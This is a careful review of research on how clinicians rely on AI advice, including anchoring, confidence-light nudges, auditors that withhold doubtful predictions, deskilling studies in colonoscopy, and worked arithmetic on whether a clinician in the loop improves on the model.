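Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one sees. A clinician who reads the model's answer before thinking about the case may adjust from that answer instead of forming a separate opinion. Rosbach and colleagues estimated this effect in their tumour-cell experiment. In their statistical model, the expert's earlier unaided estimate had a weight of 0.55 in the final estimate, and the AI's prediction had 0.44.

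The second figure probably overstates the AI's influence. An expert who misjudged an image at first would tend to get closer to the truth on a second look, even without help. The AI's predictions were often close to the truth too, so some of the 0.44 would have appeared even if the experts had never seen them. But it can't all be an artefact, because the experts also moved towards inaccurate predictions, though less strongly.

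Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the weight experts gave the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight they gave their own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Harmful reversals were equally common, at 19 in 280 estimates in each condition. After a harmful reversal, the expert's estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This difference could easily be chance, because each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely, though Rosbach and colleagues took it as a sign that time pressure makes the errors more severe.

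Relying on an AI tool when time is short can be sensible. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, describes an experiment in which time limits reduced clinicians' unaided diagnostic performance. Clinicians who had the AI's help under the same limits did as well as colleagues without limits. The same reliance becomes harmful when the tool is wrong and clinicians have no time to check it.

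Clinicians' confidence is a poor warning sign of overreliance. The pathology experts felt more confident with the AI than without it (3.64 against 3.30 on a five-point scale), and they relied on it more for the estimates they felt more confident about. We don't know whether the confidence or the reliance came first, since agreeing with a computer may itself make people feel sure.

### Persuasive text and fear of blame

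LLMs write fluently and rarely sound unsure, so many people suspect that clinicians defer to them more than to a bare risk score. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The nearest evidence is an experiment, reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, in which clinicians agreed more often with advice phrased as an instruction than with advice that neutrally described the finding. Showing evidence with the advice may have a similar effect, as with the dermatology citations that physicians mistakenly thought supported a wrong answer.

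A clinician may also follow the software because overriding it feels legally risky. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinicians were reluctant to dismiss a warning that called for action to avoid severe harm. In another study it cites, emergency physicians were deciding whether to send home patients with acute heart failure, and they were less likely to use a prediction that put the risk below their own assessment.

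Fear of blame mostly pushes clinicians towards more admissions, tests and treatment. It does not explain why a clinician would accept false reassurance, and it can explain little of the deference in vignette experiments, where no patient can sue. In a hospital, it may add to the deference those experiments measured.

### Factors that recur across 45 studies

Jackson and colleagues screened 5,850 papers and kept 45 that each had at least 30 clinicians and tested some factor that might change how well AI advice works. Four factors came up often.

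| Factor | Studies | Consistent findings | Conflicting or missing findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's expertise | 34 | Experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful in 4 of 5 studies | AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in 9 studies, non-experts more in 6 and experts more in 2 |
| Explanations of the output | 19 | None | Performance improved in 5 studies, did not change in 6 and got worse in 2 |
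| Whether the advice was right | 13 | Wrong advice reduced performance in 9 of 10 studies | Wrong advice usually lowered clinicians' confidence in their decisions, with one exception |
| Attitude to AI beforehand | 11 | Attitude predicted acceptance of advice in 10 of 11 studies | No study measured the effect on performance |

The calculation at the start of this section helps explain the conflict over expertise. An expert who is more accurate than the model gains little from it, and one who is less accurate can gain a lot, so expertise alone does not predict the benefit. Jackson and colleagues argue similarly that experts accept less advice, so they lose out when the AI correctly contradicts them and are safer when it is wrong. Two of the 45 studies found directly that experts followed incorrect advice less often than non-experts. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial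 Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later breast-imaging simulation, reported a very large protective effect of training level, with an odds ratio of 0.09. It included only 20 residents, and the paper recommends larger studies to check the figure.

The 45 studies have large gaps. Only two took place in real clinical settings, only three used LLMs, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. Only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. Only one followed clinicians' use of AI over time, and none gave them feedback on their performance. Jackson and colleagues recommend studying feedback, which seems right, although the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study saw the outcome of every decision and still believed in a meaningless label.

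### Training, explanations and answering first

There is only weak evidence that teaching clinicians about AI, the most obvious remedy, reduces deference. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. In Jackson and colleagues' review, educational interventions did not change clinicians' trust in AI, and greater knowledge of AI had no effect on performance in one study and harmed it in another.

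By contrast, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that LLMs help physicians more when the physicians also receive AI-literacy training. Both findings could be true if training teaches physicians to get more out of good answers without helping them recognise bad ones. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

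Explanations also seem to make AI advice more persuasive unless the clinician can spot the flaw in them. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice. In three, including one of those two, explanations made clinicians perform worse when the AI was wrong. Two others found that explaining wrong advice reduced trust in it, but Jabbour's study showed that clinicians easily miss even glaring flaws in an explanation.

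*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that when users disagreed with a model, explanations led them to spend longer on the decision. The paper suggests this may be a form of "cognitive forcing", in which a design makes people stop and reason before they accept an answer. The extra time is encouraging, but it does not mean that the final decisions were better.

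The little evidence available does not favour having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's, a remedy that would make sense if anchoring is part of the problem. In one study in Jackson and colleagues' review that compared the two orders, clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered alone first, and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model contradicted them.

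Neither result rules out the remedy. Overall performance can rise simply because clinicians follow a good model more often, and the dermatology study had no group that saw the model's answer first. Recording a first answer also lets a hospital count how often the tool turned a wrong decision into a right one, and how often it did the reverse.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Another approach is to tell clinicians how far to trust each output. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested displaying the AI's certainty. In one, displaying it improved diagnostic performance overall, but performance fell when the AI expressed high certainty. In the other, experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, but non-experts did not.

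The best test so far comes from the group in Pakistan that ran the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians, who each diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw the recommendations alone, and the other also saw a "nudge", a change to the display that steers attention without restricting choices.

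The nudge had two parts. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Beside each recommendation was a percentage and a coloured light, based on the average confidence of three LLMs that had rated the recommendation. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences sets out the rule for the colours:

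- Red: average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange: average confidence is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green: average confidence is 100%. A standard safety warning stays on the screen.

The registered plan was for a single supervised session of about 75 minutes, with the vignettes in random order. Everyone would see the same pre-written recommendations, so that skill at prompting could not affect the results. Participants needed at least ten hours of training in using LLMs. Blinded reviewers scored the answers on much the same points as in the earlier trial.

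Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016), so the effect could be trivial or very large. In the group's first trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points. The two figures can't be used to estimate how much of that loss the nudge recovers, because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the second trial had no group with error-free advice.

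As before, the average covers vignettes with right and wrong recommendations, so the gain on the three flawed ones may have been about 15 points. Physicians might also have become more or less willing to use the correct recommendations, which only the two rates of appropriate reliance would show. Because the same physicians received both parts of the nudge, the trial cannot show whether the reminder about accuracy contributed to the gain or the light produced all of it.

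Even so, this is the most promising result among the remedies. Other studies mostly tried to make clinicians more careful in general, while the light showed them where to be careful, which directly reduces the effort of checking.

### When the rating models share the error

The light works only if the rating models detect the advising model's errors. According to the registration, the three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so one of the three ratings was a self-assessment.

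This may not have mattered much in the trial. The researchers had inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating flawed reasoning that it had not produced and might easily reject. A model is more likely to approve a mistake on a second reading if it made the mistake itself. Models from different companies can also make the same mistake, for example because they learned from the same outdated guideline or because the vignette omits a crucial fact.

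Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the advising model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and each of three rater models independently misses 20% of wrong answers. All three miss 0.8% of wrong answers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so they all approve a wrong answer about once in 1,250 cases. If the raters instead share the advising model's error in half of the wrong cases, they all approve a wrong answer in about 5 of every 100 cases, more than 60 times as often.

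If the raters also approve all 90 correct answers, about 5 of every 95 approved answers are wrong. This is better than the original 10% error rate, so the green light is informative. But the remaining errors carry a green light, and a physician who has learned to save effort on green answers will be least likely to check them. The study in which performance fell when the AI expressed high certainty suggests this danger is real.

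Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Two raters make the same error as ChatGPT and rate its recommendation 98%, while the third rates it 80%. The average is 92%, so the light is orange, just as it would be if all three had given 92%. Showing the lowest rating or the spread would alert the physician to the disagreement, but would also produce more false alarms. A fair test of any such display would use errors the advising model actually made and report how many received each colour.

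### Withholding doubtful predictions

A more drastic remedy is to hide outputs that are probably wrong, so that nobody can follow them. Brown and colleagues simulated this with emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. One model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care within a day, and another predicted at discharge who would return within 30 days. The researchers tried three versions of an "auditor", a separate program that estimated which predictions were likely to be wrong or uncertain. The simulation withheld those predictions.

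The researchers simulated clinicians' reactions rather than recruiting clinicians. They took the original decisions from the records and applied rules for how clinicians would react to a prediction. The simulated clinicians always accepted the prediction for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or came in with a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. They changed their decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had expected, an assumption based partly on the research about legal worries.

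The table gives the area under the curve for the realistic models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the range across the three auditors.

| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
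| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Withholding predictions lost most of the models' benefit at triage, where the models outperformed clinicians, but prevented most or all of their harm at discharge, where clinicians did better. Brown and colleagues see promise in this approach, but the discharge results also support not installing the model. Clinicians at Beth Israel did better alone than with any version of the auditor. Withholding beat both alternatives only at Vanderbilt, where it scored 0.914, compared with 0.905 for clinicians alone.

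The auditors may also have been harder to train because they learned from the model's mistakes on its own training data, where a model usually makes fewer mistakes than it will on new patients. Brown and colleagues worried that an auditor might systematically withhold the model's output for one group of patients and deny them its benefits. They compared error rates by race, age and sex and did not find this in their experiments.

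Brown and colleagues point out that real clinicians could start to ignore predictions that appear only some of the time, or could learn that the system hides its bad predictions and then trust the visible ones even more. The earlier experiment on treating respiratory failure gives some reason for concern, since withholding incorrect predictions recovered less than half of the accuracy that clinicians had lost by seeing them. Brown and colleagues propose a blinded trial comparing full display, selective display and no AI.

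## Does working with AI weaken clinicians' own skills?

A clinician's check of a model's output is only as good as the clinician's own ability to do the task. A radiologist who can no longer recognise a tumour on an unmarked scan cannot tell that the software has missed one. Colleagues may not notice the decline, because the software makes up for most of it. Suppose a polyp detector marks 90 of every 100 polyps and an endoscopist finds 7 of the other 10. If the endoscopist's skill declines and they find only 5 of those 10, the combined total falls from 97 to 95, which hardly anyone would notice, but the number of missed polyps rises from 3 to 5. The decline would matter much more on a day when the detector is out of order.

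Deskilling can only happen to clinicians who once had the skill. A trainee who has always worked with software may never acquire it. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, calls this "never-skilling" in The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025). Researchers detect deskilling by comparing the same people's unaided work before and after they use AI. To detect never-skilling, they would have to compare trainees who learned with AI with those who learned without it.

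*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. These are opinions about the future, and they may overstate or understate the actual loss. Most direct measurements of clinicians' performance without AI come from colonoscopy, where clinics routinely count what each endoscopist finds.

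### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The clinics installed a polyp detector in late 2021 for a trial that automatically switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those from the "off" days in the three months after it. They excluded each clinic's first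 100 colonoscopies after installation to give the endoscopists time to get used to the tool.

Endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) before the detector was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This relative fall of about 20% is close to that in the detection rate, but it was not statistically significant. The count varies more from patient to patient, so the same fall is harder to distinguish from chance. Advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed level at about 0.06 per examination.

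With the detector on, endoscopists found an adenoma in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%). The detector seems to help if a clinic compares this rate with the 22.4% on "off" days, but not if it uses the 28.4% from before installation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, because endoscopists in the unaided groups may already have been using AI on other patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 such trials, in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Zhou considers the suggestion hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether the unaided endoscopists had used AI.

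### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists at clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would reduce the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would increase it. Adjusting for sex and age group left the result almost unchanged. Budzyń and colleagues did not know why 37% of the patients had a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for the reason.

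That gap matters because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas.

The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. If endoscopists hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Zhou considers this an important omission and adds that it is unclear whether all the patients later examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

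The results with the detector on also suggest that something besides skill had changed. In a randomised trial cited by Budzyń and colleagues, the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. A gain of that size would have raised the original 28.4% to about 34%, but the clinics reached only 25.3%. A change in patients would explain why detection was low both with and without the detector. Deskilling could explain both results only if it also impaired examinations in which the detector was marking polyps.

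The fall was also much larger among the five women endoscopists, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women so much more, so the women's high starting rate, based on 208 examinations, may have been partly due to chance.

Even if AI did cause the fall, three months was probably too short for the endoscopists to forget what an adenoma looks like, especially as they still did nearly half of their examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who regularly use such tools become less motivated and focused without them. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. An endoscopist used to waiting for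 the AI's box may search the screen less thoroughly without it. The result for the patient is the same either way, but a lapse of attention should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

In their published reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?* also treats the finding as an early signal.

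### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed computer-aided detectors in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the detector to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They divided endoscopists into high detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre installed the software, and low detectors, who had found them in fewer.

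They tracked each group with cumulative-sum analysis, which keeps a running score of results against a target. A common version works like this:

New score = previous score + (result − target)

The result is 1 if the endoscopist finds an adenoma and 0 if not. With a target of 25%, each examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the score, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. The score of an endoscopist who finds adenomas in 25% of patients hovers around zero. One who finds them in 30% gains about 5 points over 100 examinations, and loses them over the next 100 if the rate falls to 20%. On a graph, the slope of the line shows current performance, and a bend shows roughly when performance changed, which a comparison of two averages, like the one in Poland, cannot show.

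In examinations without the AI detector, the learning curves of clinicians with high detection rates accelerated, meaning they sustained a higher detection rate. The curves of clinicians with low detection rates did not change significantly. Neither group showed the decline that deskilling would produce.

According to an editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, it covered only one centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the detector among its authors. Endoscopists may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a small loss of skill.

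*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that endoscopists found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the detector, with a cancer detection rate more than twice as high. The letter proposes that the detector distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. That is possible, but distraction seems unlikely to halve the number of invasive cancers they find, because experienced endoscopists rarely overlook them. The patients in the two sets of rooms may have differed in a way the matching did not capture.

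### A Norwegian study that removed the detector

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each endoscopist worked first without an AI detector, then with one, then without it again. Before the study, six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because Norway's registry records this without waiting for a laboratory result.

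| Endoscopists | Finding counted | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | Any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group's performance changed significantly between the two unaided periods. Of the six experienced endoscopists, three did better and three did worse. The study could still have missed a modest loss, since the experienced group's odds ratio of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) is compatible with a fall of up to about 5 percentage points. It also could not have detected a loss confined to polyps smaller than 5 mm.

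Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland was temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using the detector on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any habit of waiting for its box to appear could have worn off in Norway. This would explain why the Norwegian and Polish results differ, but not the Japanese result, because the centre in Japan used AI in half its rooms throughout. Perhaps endoscopists search less carefully in the first months and later adjust, which would appear in a three-year trend only as a brief dip. The simpler explanation is that much of the Polish fall came from the change in patients.

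The studies give little reason to think that experienced endoscopists lose their skill within a few years if they keep doing some examinations unaided. They don't show what happens when a tool is always on. Lenharo describes accountants who had used an automated system that didn't involve AI for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Trainees who may never learn

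The physician Rachael Bedard believes that AI has improved her own practice but worries that it harms her students and residents (*AI made me a better doctor*, in The Straits Times, 2026). *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a mostly optimistic commentary on AI, also warns that early-career physicians may fail to acquire essential skills. The argument is plausible because beginners, unlike experts, may have nothing to compare the AI's output with.

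No study has yet shown that working with AI weakens clinicians' own skills. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports that trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of 33 examinations with AI and 27.2% of 81 without it. This difference reflects how trainees perform with help, and they could do equally well with AI even if they were learning nothing.

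The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists are a better test, because the researchers took the detector away. They had about 17 months more practice in the last period than in the first, yet their unaided detection had not improved significantly (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). This estimate adjusts for differences between the endoscopists but not for the change in patient mix, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The detector may have kept them from learning, or they may have had little left to learn. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison group of trainees who never used the detector.

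The clearest evidence of a failure to learn comes from programming. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The trial covered one short task, so it does not show that the engineers would fail to learn over a whole training period.

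Studies of medical students and residents mostly measure whether they accept wrong advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that students who had not yet begun clinical placements gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest. The students did not seem to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful advice. In Spain, Redacción Médica's *El riesgo de 'deskilling' médico* (2026) reported that delegating complex tasks to generative AI made residents more vulnerable when the models failed, and presented this as deskilling. But the experiments on automation bias showed that fully skilled doctors can also follow a failing model. Researchers would have to test the residents without AI to show that a skill was lost or missing.

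In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 qualitative study of general-practice trainees in Germany, participants commonly formed their own diagnostic ideas before using AI to challenge them. They also worried that heavy use could keep them from fully developing independent reasoning. Like the survey of US health workers, the study documents people's fears but does not show whether their skills have changed.

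### Skills that medicine can afford to lose

Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the newer techniques improved until surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

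Surgeons could let the old skill decline because the new methods also came to cover the emergencies that had required it. This argument is much weaker when a hospital relies on the skill to catch the tool's mistakes. If a hospital justifies using an AI mammogram reader by saying that a radiologist checks every image, it cannot also treat the radiologist's ability to read mammograms as obsolete. It would first have to show that the software is safe without the check and arrange for mammograms to be read when the software is unavailable.

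In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that AI leads to "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who relies on the detector to spot polyps might put more effort into bringing the whole bowel wall into view, which the detector cannot do. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills staff need when the AI is absent or misleading. AI could reasonably improve care in this way, but the Polish data do not show the benefit, since detection with the AI on was no higher than before it was introduced.

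In a letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that endoscopists who wait for the software to mark lesions may miss those it does not detect. They want trainees to be taught specifically about serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas but can also lead to cancer.

### Scheduled work without AI

Both letters recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues say this practice could take place in routine work or simulation, and they want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov also recommend structured competence tests for trainees. Some medical schools have considered banning AI in the first years of training, according to The New York Times. Medical Brief describes a method in which supervisors ask learners how they think the AI reached its answer.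 Hayden and colleagues propose that teachers discuss AI-assisted cases with students afterwards.

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals have begun to adopt safeguards for physicians' skills. They are doing so without evidence that any of these safeguards works. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

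The colonoscopy studies come close to testing scheduled unaided work, although they were not designed to. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their later examinations without AI, probably more than most hospitals would schedule, but their unaided detection still fell. Unaided detection did not fall in Japan, where half the rooms had no detector. Neither study included endoscopists who always had AI, so we cannot tell whether the unaided work protected anyone. A proper trial would randomly assign endoscopists to constant AI, AI with scheduled unaided days, or no AI, and regularly test all of them without AI.

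Unaided practice may also harm patients. If the AI caused the whole increase in detection among the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists, from 31.9% to 39.5%, switching it off would lead them to miss a sizeable polyp in about 8 of every 100 patients. Simulation on recorded procedures would avoid this, but it may not reproduce the lapse of attention that Budzyń and colleagues suspect.

Separate audits take few resources, and they are the only way for a hospital to learn whether unaided performance is changing. But a hospital can rarely learn much about one clinician from them. By the usual sample-size formula, it would need about 820 unaided examinations before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the loss reported in Poland. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 before and 34 after. To detect a loss that large, a hospital would have to combine the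 results of many clinicians or wait years.

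## Does keeping a clinician in the loop improve decisions?

"Human in the loop" means that a person reviews a model's output or makes the decision before the output affects a patient. Whether this improves decisions depends on what it is compared with, and people who disagree about it are often making different comparisons.

Most trials compare clinicians who have a model with clinicians who don't. The result helps a hospital decide whether to install the model, but it does not show whether the clinician adds anything to it. To find that out, researchers also have to score the model's own answers to the same cases, which is easy when the cases are written down. It is much harder to compare a working service in which clinicians review the model's outputs with one in which the outputs reach patients unreviewed. A model's test score is a poor substitute for such a trial, because in a test somebody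 has already examined the patient and written up the findings.

### A clinician, a model and 1,000 cases

Suppose a clinician working alone is right in 70% of 1,000 cases, a model is right in 90%, and their mistakes are independent. The clinician sees the model's advice and responds like the dermatology physicians described earlier, who adopted 64.3% of correct advice and resisted 64.6% of wrong advice.

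| Clinician's first answer | Model's answer | Cases | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.7 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 630 | 630 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.7 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 70 | 70 × 0.646 = 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.3 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 270 | 270 × 0.643 = 174 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 30 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 849 |

Together they are right in about 849 cases, which is 149 more than the clinician alone and 51 fewer than the model alone. The clinician rescues 45 cases that the model got wrong but rejects the model's correct answer in 96 others. To beat the model, the clinician has to rescue more cases than they lose:

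70 × share of wrong advice resisted > 270 × (1 − share of correct advice adopted)

Better resistance to wrong advice can't achieve this by itself. A clinician who resisted every wrong output would rescue all 70 cases but still lose 96, for a total of 874. If resistance stays at 64.6%, clinicians have to adopt correct advice more than 83% of the time, up from 64.3%, and even with perfect resistance they have to adopt it more than 74% of the time. Making clinicians more suspicious of the model in general would probably backfire here, because they disagree with it nearly four times as often when it is right as when it is wrong.

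Some clinicians adopt correct advice far less often than this. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists adopted correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and kept their own correct answer in 487 of 569 (85.6%). With those rates, the pair in the example would be right in 717 cases, hardly better than the clinician alone. *Calibrating reliance* reports a similar pattern in simulations with more than 300 medical professionals. Advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and neglect of good advice was more common than overreliance.

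The clinician and model together could also outperform the model alone if the model were less accurate. With the original reliance rates, a clinician who is right 70% of the time improves on any model that is right in less than about 81% of cases. For example, if the model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, the pair is right in 805.

The assumption that the clinician and the model make mistakes independently overstates how well they can perform together. Difficult cases tend to be difficult for both, and the more their mistakes overlap, the fewer of the model's errors the clinician can correct. In the dermatology study, the physician and the model were both wrong in 44 decisions, when independence would predict about 27.

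Another way to beat the model is to collect the judgments separately and combine them by a rule, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) likewise favours mixed groups of people and models. Suppose three clinicians from the example independently answer the same yes-or-no questions, and the hospital overrules the model only when all three contradict it. This rule would correct 34 of the model's errors and introduce 24 new ones, for a total of 910 correct answers. The gain is small, and few hospitals can spare three clinicians for every decision.

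### Results on written cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to the comparison between physicians using a model and the model alone. They gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

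The physicians had to work out for themselves how to question GPT-4, whereas the researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and pasted in each whole case. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how the physicians used GPT-4 rather than disbelief in its answers.

In the same month, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, including medicine. It used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that results measured on different scales can be combined. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination did better by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI and worse by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people.

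If the reliance rates in the worked example applied to everyone, a clinician with 90% accuracy using a model with 70% accuracy would also end up at 849, well below the clinician alone. Yet in the experiments, people who were better than the AI usually gained from it. They must have been better at telling good advice from bad, as Vaccaro and colleagues propose. In one experiment the paper describes, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with an AI that scored 73% on its own. When the same kind of participants looked for fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with an AI, less than the 73% it scored on its own.

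In almost all of these experiments, the AI gave advice on the whole question and a person made the final decision. Only three assigned people and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. The average result of those three was positive but too imprecise to be of much use.

#### AI before or after the clinician

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned conversation meant to fix the poor collaboration in Goh's trial. It used the same vignettes and scoring, and instructions that made GPT-4 analyse the case, compare its analysis with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The trial randomly assigned 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own.

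Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The 75% comparison figure comes from the AI-second group's first answers, when those physicians had only conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, a fairer comparison than the abstract's 90%, which is apparently the AI's median.

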